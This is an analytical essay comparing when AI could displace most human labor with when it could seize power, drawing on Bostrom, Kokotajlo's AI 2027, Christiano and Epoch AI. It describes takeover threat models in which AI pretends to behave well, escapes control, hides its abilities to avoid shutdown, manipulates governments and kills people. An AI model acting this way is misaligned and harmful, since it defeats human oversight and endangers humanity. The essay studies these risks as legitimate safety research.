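# Whether AI able to displace most human labor arrives before or after AI able to seize power suddenly

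## The two capability thresholds and what it means for one to come first

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe two ways in which people could lose control of their future to it. AI could gradually take over people's work and the influence that work gives them. Or one or more AI systems could seize power quickly, despite any human resistance. A sudden seizure would cut the gradual process short, so it matters whether AI that could replace people in most jobs arrives before AI that could overpower them. Much of the disagreement about this stems from differing definitions. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition of "powerful" can easily double or triple the median forecast.

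The slow route consists of ordinary economic choices. Companies hand tasks to AI because it does them better or for less, public offices do the same, and AI produces a growing share of what people read and watch. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labor and thought, voting and consumer choice lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and that this could happen without any AI system plotting to bring it about. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such accounts include only feedback that speeds the process up, and omit the conflict and organized opposition that would probably slow or redirect it.

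The sudden route is a takeover, which *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarizes it in four phases. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities increase rapidly. It then prepares in secret, pretending to behave well and escaping human control if it has to. The last phase, the only one that has to be quick, is when it acts in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

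The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, uses the terms "passive" and "active" loss of control for much the same division. "Control" can also mean several things. Bales distinguishes domination (AI holds illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people can no longer get food and shelter or build good lives) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization). Both routes involve disenfranchisement, though people could in principle stay well fed under either.

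Most accounts of the sudden route involve misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways in which training can produce it. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. A misaligned system may still be too weak to seize power, or may have aims that a takeover would not serve. Conversely, the report notes that a person could design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, and such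 a system might be doing exactly what its user intended.

### What a takeover requires

Takeover capability is the point at which an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, would probably succeed if it tried to seize control. The usual standard is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted from his book in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*). A company or government could also hold such an advantage, but takeover capability requires the AI itself to hold it, over the people who built it as well as everyone else.

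How much ability an AI needs to seize power depends on the opposition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival developer with today's systems but not over one whose AI is only slightly behind, and that rivals who can steal a trained model may never fall far behind. The same reasoning applies to an AI facing defenders with AI of their own. A system that could have overwhelmed the world of 2020 might fail against a world where banks, armies and laboratories run AI nearly as good. This assumes the defenders' AI stays on their side, which is a large assumption if all of it has similar flaws. So the threshold for takeover can rise as defenders' AI improves. The threshold for displacing labor is steadier, because AI has to match human workers, whose abilities change slowly.

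Bostrom listed six abilities that would matter most to an AI that was trying to take control, and called them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8* gives the use of each:

- **Intelligence amplification:** raising its own intelligence.
- **Strategizing:** reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- **Social manipulation:** escaping human control, winning support and getting others to act as it wishes.
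- **Hacking:** stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again escaping human control.
- **Technology research:** creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- **Economic productivity:** making money to spend on taking over the world.

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization, so two rivals can never have the same superpower at the same time.

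Economic productivity is the only ability on the list that AI directly needs to displace workers, and it needs far less of it than Bostrom's standard. Software that does the books as well as a bookkeeper, for less money, can displace bookkeepers without out-producing the rest of the world. Paid work also uses the other five abilities, since salespeople persuade and security testers hack, but at the level of an ordinary professional and in the service of an employer. Bostrom thought it conceivable that a large enough collection of human-like digital minds would have the productivity superpower but lack the one for strategy. The opposite imbalance is also possible, and a single strong skill might be enough to start it. For example, an AI that excelled at AI research could use that skill to build the social skills it lacked.

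Such skills might not give an AI power. In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size before humans had no such effect. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that, from the outside, AI looks better suited to producing things than to war, which also takes heavy investment in personnel and equipment. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and he thought governments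 were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose to it. He made an exception for abrupt jumps in capability that took the world by surprise.

These objections don't refute the definition, but they bear on how high the threshold is and are a reason to distinguish general ability from takeover capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes this distinction, between AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks and AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities. It also lists converting a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge, which a government racing to build such AI could fail.

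### What displacement requires

AI reaches displacement capability when it could do most paid work as well and as cheaply as people, whether or not anyone uses it that way. This threshold is close to OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but adds a condition about price. OpenAI's wording is open to interpretation. The policy writer Dean Ball held that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at least met the definition, while Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence that she and many others who worry about catastrophic risk from AI disagreed.

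Cotra imagines removing all the people from a sector of the economy and looks at what happens to its output. Here *h* is the share of output the sector would lose without its people, and *m* is the share it would lose without its machines. Cotra's newsletter then sets out three milestones.

*Adequacy* comes when *h* first drops below 100%, so that machines alone can produce something, however badly. Farming is nowhere near it. Modern farms have far more machinery than farms had in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the plows and combine harvesters would sit idle and people would starve, as they would have then. Cotra guesses that without the machines, yields would fall by well over 90%. The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive.

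*Parity* comes when *m* first exceeds *h*, meaning that losing the AI would set the work back more than losing the people. People may still be better at many parts of the work at that stage, and removing them would set it back significantly.

*Supremacy* comes when *h* turns negative, meaning that output rises when people are removed. Chess has already reached this point. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone, because a human partner can draw against a strong program only by deferring to the machine on every move.

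Displacement capability falls somewhere between parity and supremacy, across enough sectors to cover most paid work. If AI does a job as well and as cheaply as a person, replacing the person costs the employer roughly nothing, and *h* is close to zero once enough AI is in place. The amount of AI in place matters because Cotra's milestones depend on the machines that exist at the time. Suppose a cheap robot could do every job on a farm. Farming would pass displacement capability as soon as the robot went on sale, but would not reach even adequacy until factories had built enough robots to bring in some of a harvest. The difference is small for software because copies are quick to make.

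Cotra expects the moment of adequacy in AI research to pass unobserved, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just manage it. Her milestones do, however, set a latest point for takeover capability. By the time AI reaches supremacy in its own production, meaning the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants behind it, she writes that every country would rely on a fully automated military and taking over would be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted to. How much earlier takeover capability could come is disputed.

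### Four dates and six orders

Each threshold has a corresponding event. D-cap is the date of displacement capability, and D-real is the date of realized displacement, when AI has replaced people in most paid work. T-cap is the date of takeover capability, and T-act is the date of a takeover attempt, when AI with that capability tries to seize control. An attempt by a weaker system does not count.

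The gap between T-cap and T-act is easy to overlook because so much writing about takeover treats being able to seize power as the same thing as seizing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for losing control to AI: the systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. T-cap combines the capabilities with the opportunity, since an AI with no way to affect the world would fail if it tried to seize power. T-act adds the propensity. Bales, drawing on a tradition in political philosophy, argues that the ability may matter by itself, because a being that could control people at will, without having to heed their interests, plausibly dominates them even if it never exercises that control.

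AI cannot replace people in work it is unable to do, and T-act by definition cannot come before T-cap. Ignoring ties, these two constraints reduce the 24 orders of the four dates to six. Preemption means that T-act comes before D-real, so AI moves to seize control while people still hold most jobs.

| Order of the dates | Preemption? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| T-cap, T-act, D-cap, D-real | Yes | AI tries to seize control before it could do most paid work |
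| T-cap, D-cap, T-act, D-real | Yes | AI that could take over waits until AI could also do most paid work, then acts before employers have replaced most workers |
| D-cap, T-cap, T-act, D-real | Yes | AI could do most paid work first, then becomes able to take over and tries to, all before employers have replaced most workers |
| T-cap, D-cap, D-real, T-act | No | AI could take over early on but acts only after it has replaced people at work |
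| D-cap, T-cap, D-real, T-act | No | AI becomes able to take over while replacement is under way, and acts only after it is complete |
| D-cap, D-real, T-cap, T-act | No | AI has replaced people at work before any AI could seize control |

If a takeover comes first and succeeds, the later D dates are when displacement would have happened without it. Any of the four dates may never arrive.

The preemption argument holds that AI able to displace most labor is already able to take over, so that a sudden takeover would cut the gradual route short. Three quantities decide whether it works. The first is the lead of takeover capability over displacement capability, D-cap minus T-cap. Then there is the adoption gap, D-real minus D-cap, which is how long the economy takes to put AI into the jobs it could do. The last is the AI's wait, T-act minus T-cap. Preemption happens exactly when

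wait < lead + adoption gap.

The argument therefore requires T-cap to come no later than D-cap, so that the lead is zero or more. The adoption gap must also be long enough to leave time for a takeover, unless the lead alone is long enough. Finally, the AI must choose to act, because the wait is infinite if it never does.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI could do most paid work in 2030 but employers take ten years to adopt it. If AI also becomes able to take over in 2030, a takeover in 2034 preempts displacement, but one in 2041 does not. If takeover capability instead arrives in 2033 and the AI acts in 2035, the takeover still preempts displacement. The argument fails in this case, though, because AI could do most jobs before it could take over. Showing that displacement capability comes first therefore refutes the argument without ruling out the outcome it predicts.

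The adoption gap may not close at an even pace. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a theoretical model of how firms combine human and AI workers. Under some conditions, firms reduce their human share continuously as AI improves. Under others, the industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, and a small further improvement in AI can wipe out the all-human ones. An economy could go through both, with unemployment rising gradually and then spiking, so the "slow" route might finish quickly. Opposition from workers and voters, which Jedlička expects, would instead delay D-real while leaving D-cap where it is, so a takeover would have more time to come first. Resistance to automation might therefore not protect people from AI in general, although resistance that also kept AI out of armies and power grids would delay T-cap as well.

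### Two hard cases

An AI that could do every job a person can do through a computer, but no physical work, would not have reached displacement capability, because most of the world's workers farm, build, drive, cook, serve or look after others in person. (Counted by wages in a rich country, the result would be closer, so "most paid work" has to mean most jobs if the threshold is to stay fixed.) In Cotra's terms, farming would still be short of adequacy. But the same AI might well have takeover capability. Planning, persuasion, hacking, AI research and many ways of making money need little more than a network connection, and an AI trying to take over might be able to get people to do the physical work it couldn't do itself. Bostrom thought that one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough to get a superintelligent system through its secret preparations. Whether the AI could keep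 power while relying on human labor depends partly on how far away self-sufficient AI is, meaning AI and machines that could maintain and enlarge themselves without any human labor. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

The other awkward case is an AI that could seize one country but not the world. On Bostrom's definition it has no decisive strategic advantage, and it would be odd to say that humanity had lost control while most of humanity still had it. A takeover of that country would preempt gradual displacement only there. But control of one country could lead to control of the others. Forethought asks, tentatively, whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others economically and so gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. If it could,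 an AI in control of that country might do the same. It therefore makes sense to say that an AI already has takeover capability if it could seize one country and would probably go on to take the rest, but not if rivals with nearly equal AI would probably contain it within that country.

Small forces have sometimes gained a great deal of power, though people disagree about how. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, one commenter cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that the conquests owed much to disease and to the many local rebels who joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, replied that an AI would have local help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. If he is right, an observer who watched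 only for a contest between machines and people could date T-act years too late.

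## The case that takeover capability comes first

Forecasters often date the arrival of powerful AI by its effect on economic growth. Cotra, for example, has used "transformative AI" to mean software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Kokotajlo objected in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that people could lose the ability to prevent a takeover before growth had changed at all. He was comparing takeover with faster growth, but most of his reasoning also applies to job losses, because AI can only make the whole economy grow much faster by doing much of its work.

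Kokotajlo's main concern is the point of no return, when people lose most of their power to make AI less dangerous. He thinks it is more likely to be a drawn-out period than a single day. In a companion post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he gives examples in which this point comes well before any visible takeover. In one, a superhuman system is still securely confined, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and rivals will soon release their own. In another, AI is weak at everything except persuasion, and propaganda has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. No AI in the second example could seize power, so the point of no return can come even before T-cap.

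### Two effects with separate delays

Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of better AI. Kokotajlo doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, will speed up the world economy within about twenty years. Each effect needs its own set of skills and has its own delay:

date of faster growth = date AI gains the skills that raise growth + time they take to show up in output

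date of the point of no return = date AI gains the skills that bring it about + time they take to have that effect

Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two dates to coincide. They have to show that the two sets of skills are closely linked and that the delays are about equally long. But loosely connected dates could fall in either order, and he accepts that growth might speed up years before the point of no return. He leans toward the point of no return coming first because he can think of several routes to that outcome, and any one of them would be enough.

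AI could become good at politics or war before it is good at enough other things to speed up the whole economy. Kokotajlo imagines a government that takes over its country's largest computing centers and builds an AI that is worse than people at recognizing and handling objects, but better at science and at predicting what people will do. It would be a very good political adviser even though it would do warehouse work poorly. Takeover capability could also come first because replacing workers across the economy requires AI that is cheaper than they are, while a political faction could make do with a single system that cost a million dollars a day to run. Economic change may also take longer than a takeover. Companies may need years to design products, build factories and beat established competitors, while Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

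Kokotajlo argues that an AI might not need to seize power at first, because once it has neutralized the people who would stop it, waiting works in its favor. For example, if developers used a faulty method to make an AI safe, the AI would only have to help convince officials that the method worked, and many respected people would already be telling them so. Competition between several misaligned AIs might not prevent this, because all of them would gain from silencing the critics, much as European empires conquered other peoples while fighting each other. In 2020, Kokotajlo described the opposition as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". Governments and much of the public now worry about AI too, so this route looks harder than it did then.

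Takeover capability could also come first in two ways that depend on how technology spreads. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep the best AI to themselves, which would shift the balance of power but do little for the economy. Or AI might improve research tools so quickly that each generation was out of date before companies could use it. By the time the first generation had raised economic growth above its usual 3% or so a year, laboratories would have built several better ones, and one of those might be dangerous almost immediately.

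Only the points about skills and cost are reasons to expect takeover capability before displacement capability, because an AI that can't do most jobs, or can't do them cheaply, has not reached D-cap. The points about delay and hoarding show only that D-real may come late, since an AI able to do most jobs could already exist even if employers have not adopted it or cannot buy it. In one of Kokotajlo's own scenarios, the technologies that could boost growth arrive several years before an AI that could bring about the point of no return, and the AI wins because the technologies spread slowly. People lose control while they still have their jobs, but the preemption argument fails because D-cap came first.

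He also considers the possibility that the important skills all arrive together, so that AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well and cheaply. Growth would then speed up shortly after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning.

### The precedent of European conquest

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. Their ships dominated the oceans, and they held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. In his view, people outside Europe had passed their point of no return by 1700 and could do little to prevent Western domination.

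The dates only partly support him. In 1700 the Mughal Empire still governed most of India and the Qing Empire governed China, and Europeans conquered most of India and the interior of Africa after industrialization had begun. World output may also be the wrong measure to watch. Britain's population, a rough guide to output in a farming economy, grew almost three times as fast between 1500 and 1700 as over the previous five centuries, so growth in the leading countries gave some warning that didn't show in the world average. Spain fits his account better, because it conquered much of the Americas while its population growth hardly changed.

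A more serious problem is that the conquerors were human societies with their own economies. Spain had farms, shipyards and people to send, and it would have carried on if every expedition had failed. An AI in a data center gets its electricity and chips from the people it would be trying to overpower. The expeditions did rely heavily on local allies and supplies, which is closer to the AI's position, but they had a home country to fall back on. So although the precedent shows that a society can gain power over others before it outgrows them economically, it falls short of showing that an AI without its own economy could do the same.

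Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy. He isn't sure what in colonial history would correspond to misaligned AI, and he suggests that it might be better to compare sailing ships to computers and the internet, and the steam engine to AI. He concludes only that a point of no return before growth speeds up would be consistent with history.

### The sequence in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for a sequence of this kind. Its scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that leads its competitors by three to nine months and races against a Chinese rival. In one ending OpenBrain slows down, and in the other it keeps racing.

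| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | What has happened to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | A cheap public model can do everything taught in a computer science degree | AI has taken some jobs and created others, and the market for junior programmers is in turmoil |
| March 2027 | An internal model codes better than the best programmers | Little further change, because OpenBrain keeps its new models to itself |
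| July 2027 | A cheaper version, on public sale, outperforms OpenBrain's typical employee | Companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain's best internal model can automate most white-collar jobs | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen 1% in a year |
| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best people at every intellectual task | The authors give no new figure |
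| Mid-2028 | The superintelligent model is on public release | People are losing their jobs, and many go to work building robot factories |
| Late 2029 | AI runs a fast-growing economy of robots and factories | People are obsolete outside a few niche industries |
| Mid-2030 | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | |

Coding comes first because OpenBrain trains its models above all to automate its own research, so that it can pull ahead of its rivals faster. Coding is also easy to teach, because a computer can check automatically whether a program works and an AI company has huge stores of its own code to train on. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo said that real companies aim to automate AI research first "rather than, say, lawyering". He therefore expects most people to be doing their jobs much as they do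 today when superintelligence arrives.

Automated coding then starts a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI. Programming no longer holds the company back, but it also needs research taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running. That is harder to train because feedback is slow and data is scarce, so OpenBrain has its automated programmers build exercises that teach it. By about September the company has a superhuman AI researcher and its algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as they would with people alone, and superintelligence follows three months later.

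The same training that teaches a model to write code and use the web also gives it skills for a takeover, starting with hacking. Political skill comes later, when a model that learns faster than any person studies the company's internal messages. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario, writes that the story would still make sense if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The AI wouldn't need more skill than that because the people in charge already want to hear that they can safely keep racing.

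The superhuman researcher is misaligned because its training rewarded success at tasks and could check its honesty only in narrow areas. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. The researcher then designs its successor to serve its own aims instead of the company's. By December 2027 the successor is advising senior officials and could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. It prefers to wait, because people have nuclear weapons and it loses little by waiting a few years. AI 2027 calls this "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. In 2028 the AI convinces the American military that China is building dangerous new weapons, while its Chinese counterpart makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries let AI run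 new zones of robot factories, which keep spreading after they agree in 2029 to end their arms buildup.

December 2027 is therefore the scenario's point of no return, and T-cap falls at about the same time or soon after. D-cap comes later, once robots can do physical work. If only white-collar work counted, D-cap would come first, because OpenBrain could already have automated most of those jobs in October. The takeover preempts displacement if the attempt is the quiet capture of the American government, which begins in late 2027, because AI then takes control while most people are still working. The biological attack comes only after AI has replaced people at work. Co-author Scott Alexander gives a reason for this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. On his timetable, most of the economy is automated by about 2029, and a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030 because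 by then it could survive without them.

A scenario is not evidence that events will go this way, and its authors describe much of it as guesswork. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI that matches people across the board, but that their median dates were later. The order of events matters more than the dates, and it depends on AI improving faster than the economy can absorb it. The scenario allows about a year for AI to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything, though its authors think this could plausibly take up to five times as long. That slower pace would give employers more time to adopt weaker systems, but perhaps still not enough. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives only a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them.

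Governments could also change the order. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since proposed a plan to delay superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. If such a delay held back only the most capable systems, weaker AI could keep spreading through the economy, and broad automation might arrive first.

### More ways to be useful than to take over

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that AI has far more ways to be useful than to take over. Customers will pay for translation, bookkeeping, medical advice and many other services, while a takeover requires a rare combination of abilities. If AI gains skills in no particular order, some useful ones will almost certainly come before that combination, so faster economic growth should come first.

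The first half of this is hard to dispute. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, weaker systems have already made a great deal of money and alarmed everyone before a dangerous one exists. He also grants that the stock-market value of the leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than world output. But a single useful product doesn't noticeably change the growth of the world economy. To do that, AI would have to take over an unusually large share of all the tasks people do. His reply depends on the size of that share. If it is something like 30%, he finds it plausible that those tasks would include enough for at least one route to the point of no return.

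The strength of this argument depends on which tasks AI automates first. An AI that had automated translation, bookkeeping and call centers might be no closer to seizing power, but one that had automated programming, AI research and security testing would be much closer. Kokotajlo's original essay gives little reason to expect the second group to come first. *AI 2027* does, because its companies choose to automate their own research first, and so its threshold is lower. The point of no return is only two months away when the figure is a quarter of remote jobs, which is far less than 30% of all human work. The scenario supports his claim about growth less well. *AI 2027* describes GDP as already "ballooning" in December 2027, the last month in which people could still have kept control.

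## The case that broad automation of work comes first

Kokotajlo expects people to lose control while the world economy still looks fairly normal, but Paul Christiano expects the economy to look very strange first. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from useful to far more capable than people. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

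World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The test requires the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, almost any one-year doubling would pass, because it normally falls within a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

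The name "slow takeoff" is misleading. Christiano claims that AI changes the world earlier than it would in a fast takeoff, because systems well short of the most powerful ones already have large effects.

### Why weaker AI might transform the economy first

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He argues that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the more intelligent one would.

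Christiano expects AI's economic and military capabilities to grow together, rather than the economic ones coming first. In his view, a system that is slightly ahead can't easily seize control because others have AI that is nearly as good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could become superintelligent very suddenly, rejects the second step. In a 2021 debate with Christiano about the essay, he accepted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that the precursors have a proportionate effect. He noted that the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, yet earlier experimental piles had produced no useful power. Similarly, chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology,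 so it left easy improvements unused. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would make such improvements along the way.

Yudkowsky also argued that weaker AI might never show up in economic statistics. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the road for years after they worked. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because most of the delay comes from approval and distribution. And an AI that expected people to shut it down might hide its abilities.

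Like Kokotajlo's points about delay, these last objections affect D-real but not D-cap. The chimpanzee comparison is a stronger challenge to Christiano's order because it concerns what AI can do. But even this comparison doesn't imply that the ability to take over would come first. If AI became general in one jump, it would gain the skills for most work and for a takeover at about the same time.

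Using output as the test also has a problem. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI's share of the economy may be tiny until shortly before it dominates. Suppose AI produces 0.2% of world output, and AI output grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by about 5% in the first year and 20% in the second, then more than doubles in the third. The economy fails Christiano's test even though AI output has grown at a steady rate. Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

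### Erdil and Barnett on research and ordinary work

Christiano reasons from how technologies usually develop, while a later argument by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett starts from what people are paid to do. They published it in April 2025 as Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.) They were responding to heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expect much of AI's benefit to come through scientific research.

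They begin by arguing that little of past growth came from research and development (R&D). American labor productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About 0.8 points of that came from total factor productivity growth, the part that better-trained workers and additional equipment don't explain. They attribute 0.2 points to privately funded research, based on a series now published as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) attributes about a quarter of total factor productivity growth to government funding, which adds another 0.2 points. Research therefore contributed 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly a fifth. Capital, such as machinery and buildings, contributed about half.

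Spending fits this pattern. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that capital contributes about five times as much to growth as private R&D. Labor matters more than either. They estimate that 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of 1% more R&D. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, an assumption they consider unsupported, 1% more R&D would raise output by only 0.3%.

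The estimate that research's share is a fifth is probably too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series it uses covers only spillovers, which are the benefits of research to firms that didn't pay for it. The gains to the firm that did pay count as a return on capital. In the Bureau's *Private Business Sector* series on research, those gains averaged 0.24 points a year from 2020 to 2024. Adding them would bring research's share to about a third, still well short of half. Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered their estimate for public research from a quarter to a fifth in a December 2025 version of their paper, which would reduce the share.

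The feedback loop in AI research could be an exception to the historical pattern, but Erdil and Barnett doubt that it would get far on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers need experiments, experiments need computing power, and at some point somebody has to make more chips. How soon that happens depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for missing experiments. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so they borrow one for labor and capital in American manufacturing, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. When this number is below 1, adding one input without the other eventually stops helping. In the standard formula, the largest possible speedup from unlimited researchers is

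(1 / weight of experiments)^(0.7 / 0.3).

If experiments and researchers start with equal weight, the speedup is limited to about five times. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up algorithmic progress about 50 times, which under this formula would require experiments to have a weight of less than a fifth. No one knows whether manufacturing is a good guide to AI research. Erdil and Barnett call their evidence low in quality and conclude only that a runaway loop is unlikely by default.

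### What researchers do all day

Erdil and Barnett's analysis of jobs suggests that research takes much more than reasoning, so AI's skill at reasoning may not lead it to automate science before ordinary work. They judged that six of the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O*NET, an American occupational survey, need only language, logic or mathematics. These included writing papers and applying for grants. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work needed either physical presence or complex use of a computer.

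These labels are guesses, and some are debatable. For example, planning and directing studies counts as needing more than reasoning, while teaching laboratory procedures to technicians does not. But the general point holds even if a few labels change. A researcher has to carry out long projects, coordinate with colleagues, operate software and equipment, and notice when a plan has stopped working. Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time AI can do all of this well, it will already have automated a large share of more routine jobs across the economy.

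Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, apply the same reasoning to programming. Compilers already write nearly all machine code, and programmers still have jobs. AI may likewise write most of a program while people decide what the program should do, keep it maintainable and avoid early choices that are hard to reverse. Automatic tests grade such work poorly, so it is harder to train AI to do it. They conclude that software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs AI automates partly and among the last it automates completely.

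In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation published by Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett explain why they expect ordinary skills to be hard for AI. Nearly everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, and people differ little in how well they do it, which suggests that evolution has refined the underlying abilities. In chess, by contrast, getting a program from club level to world champion level took about 100,000 times as much computing power, so human players must span a huge range of ability in a skill that evolution never refined. Erdil expects widely shared skills to be harder for AI than rare ones. He cites an Anthropic model that had learned from countless guides how to play a Pokémon game but still took about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

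That was in early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Erdil admitted at the time that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue. His argument also counts against the order he and Barnett propose. If physical dexterity is especially hard for AI, then the automation of cleaning, building and nursing should come late, and so should D-cap.

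### Economic value and order

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, which Barnett spelled out in the article's LessWrong comments, is that automating R&D alone would raise economic output by significantly less than automating labor broadly. The second is that AI will automate a large share of the general workforce before it fully takes over research.

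Broad automation could produce most of AI's economic value even if it doesn't come first. Suppose AI automates all AI research in 2028 and most other work in 2032. Nearly all the economic value would still come from the other work, because far more people do it. But AI would have had four years to improve itself before most workers faced competition from it, which could be enough time to become capable of takeover. The growth figures that take up much of the article are therefore only indirect evidence of which threshold comes first, in that they suggest where companies can earn the most.

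Critics have focused on AI research, which may be easier to automate than research in general. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them could save money even while AI is still costly to run. Their field is lightly regulated, and their employers understand the job well. Mistakes also matter less in their work, because one very good idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon needs to be reliable every time. A government worried about its rivals might also automate research on weapons, chips and cyberattacks first, even if automating office work would do more for the economy. In Erdil and Barnett's favor, research has fewer established methods to learn from, since it means attempting things nobody has done before.

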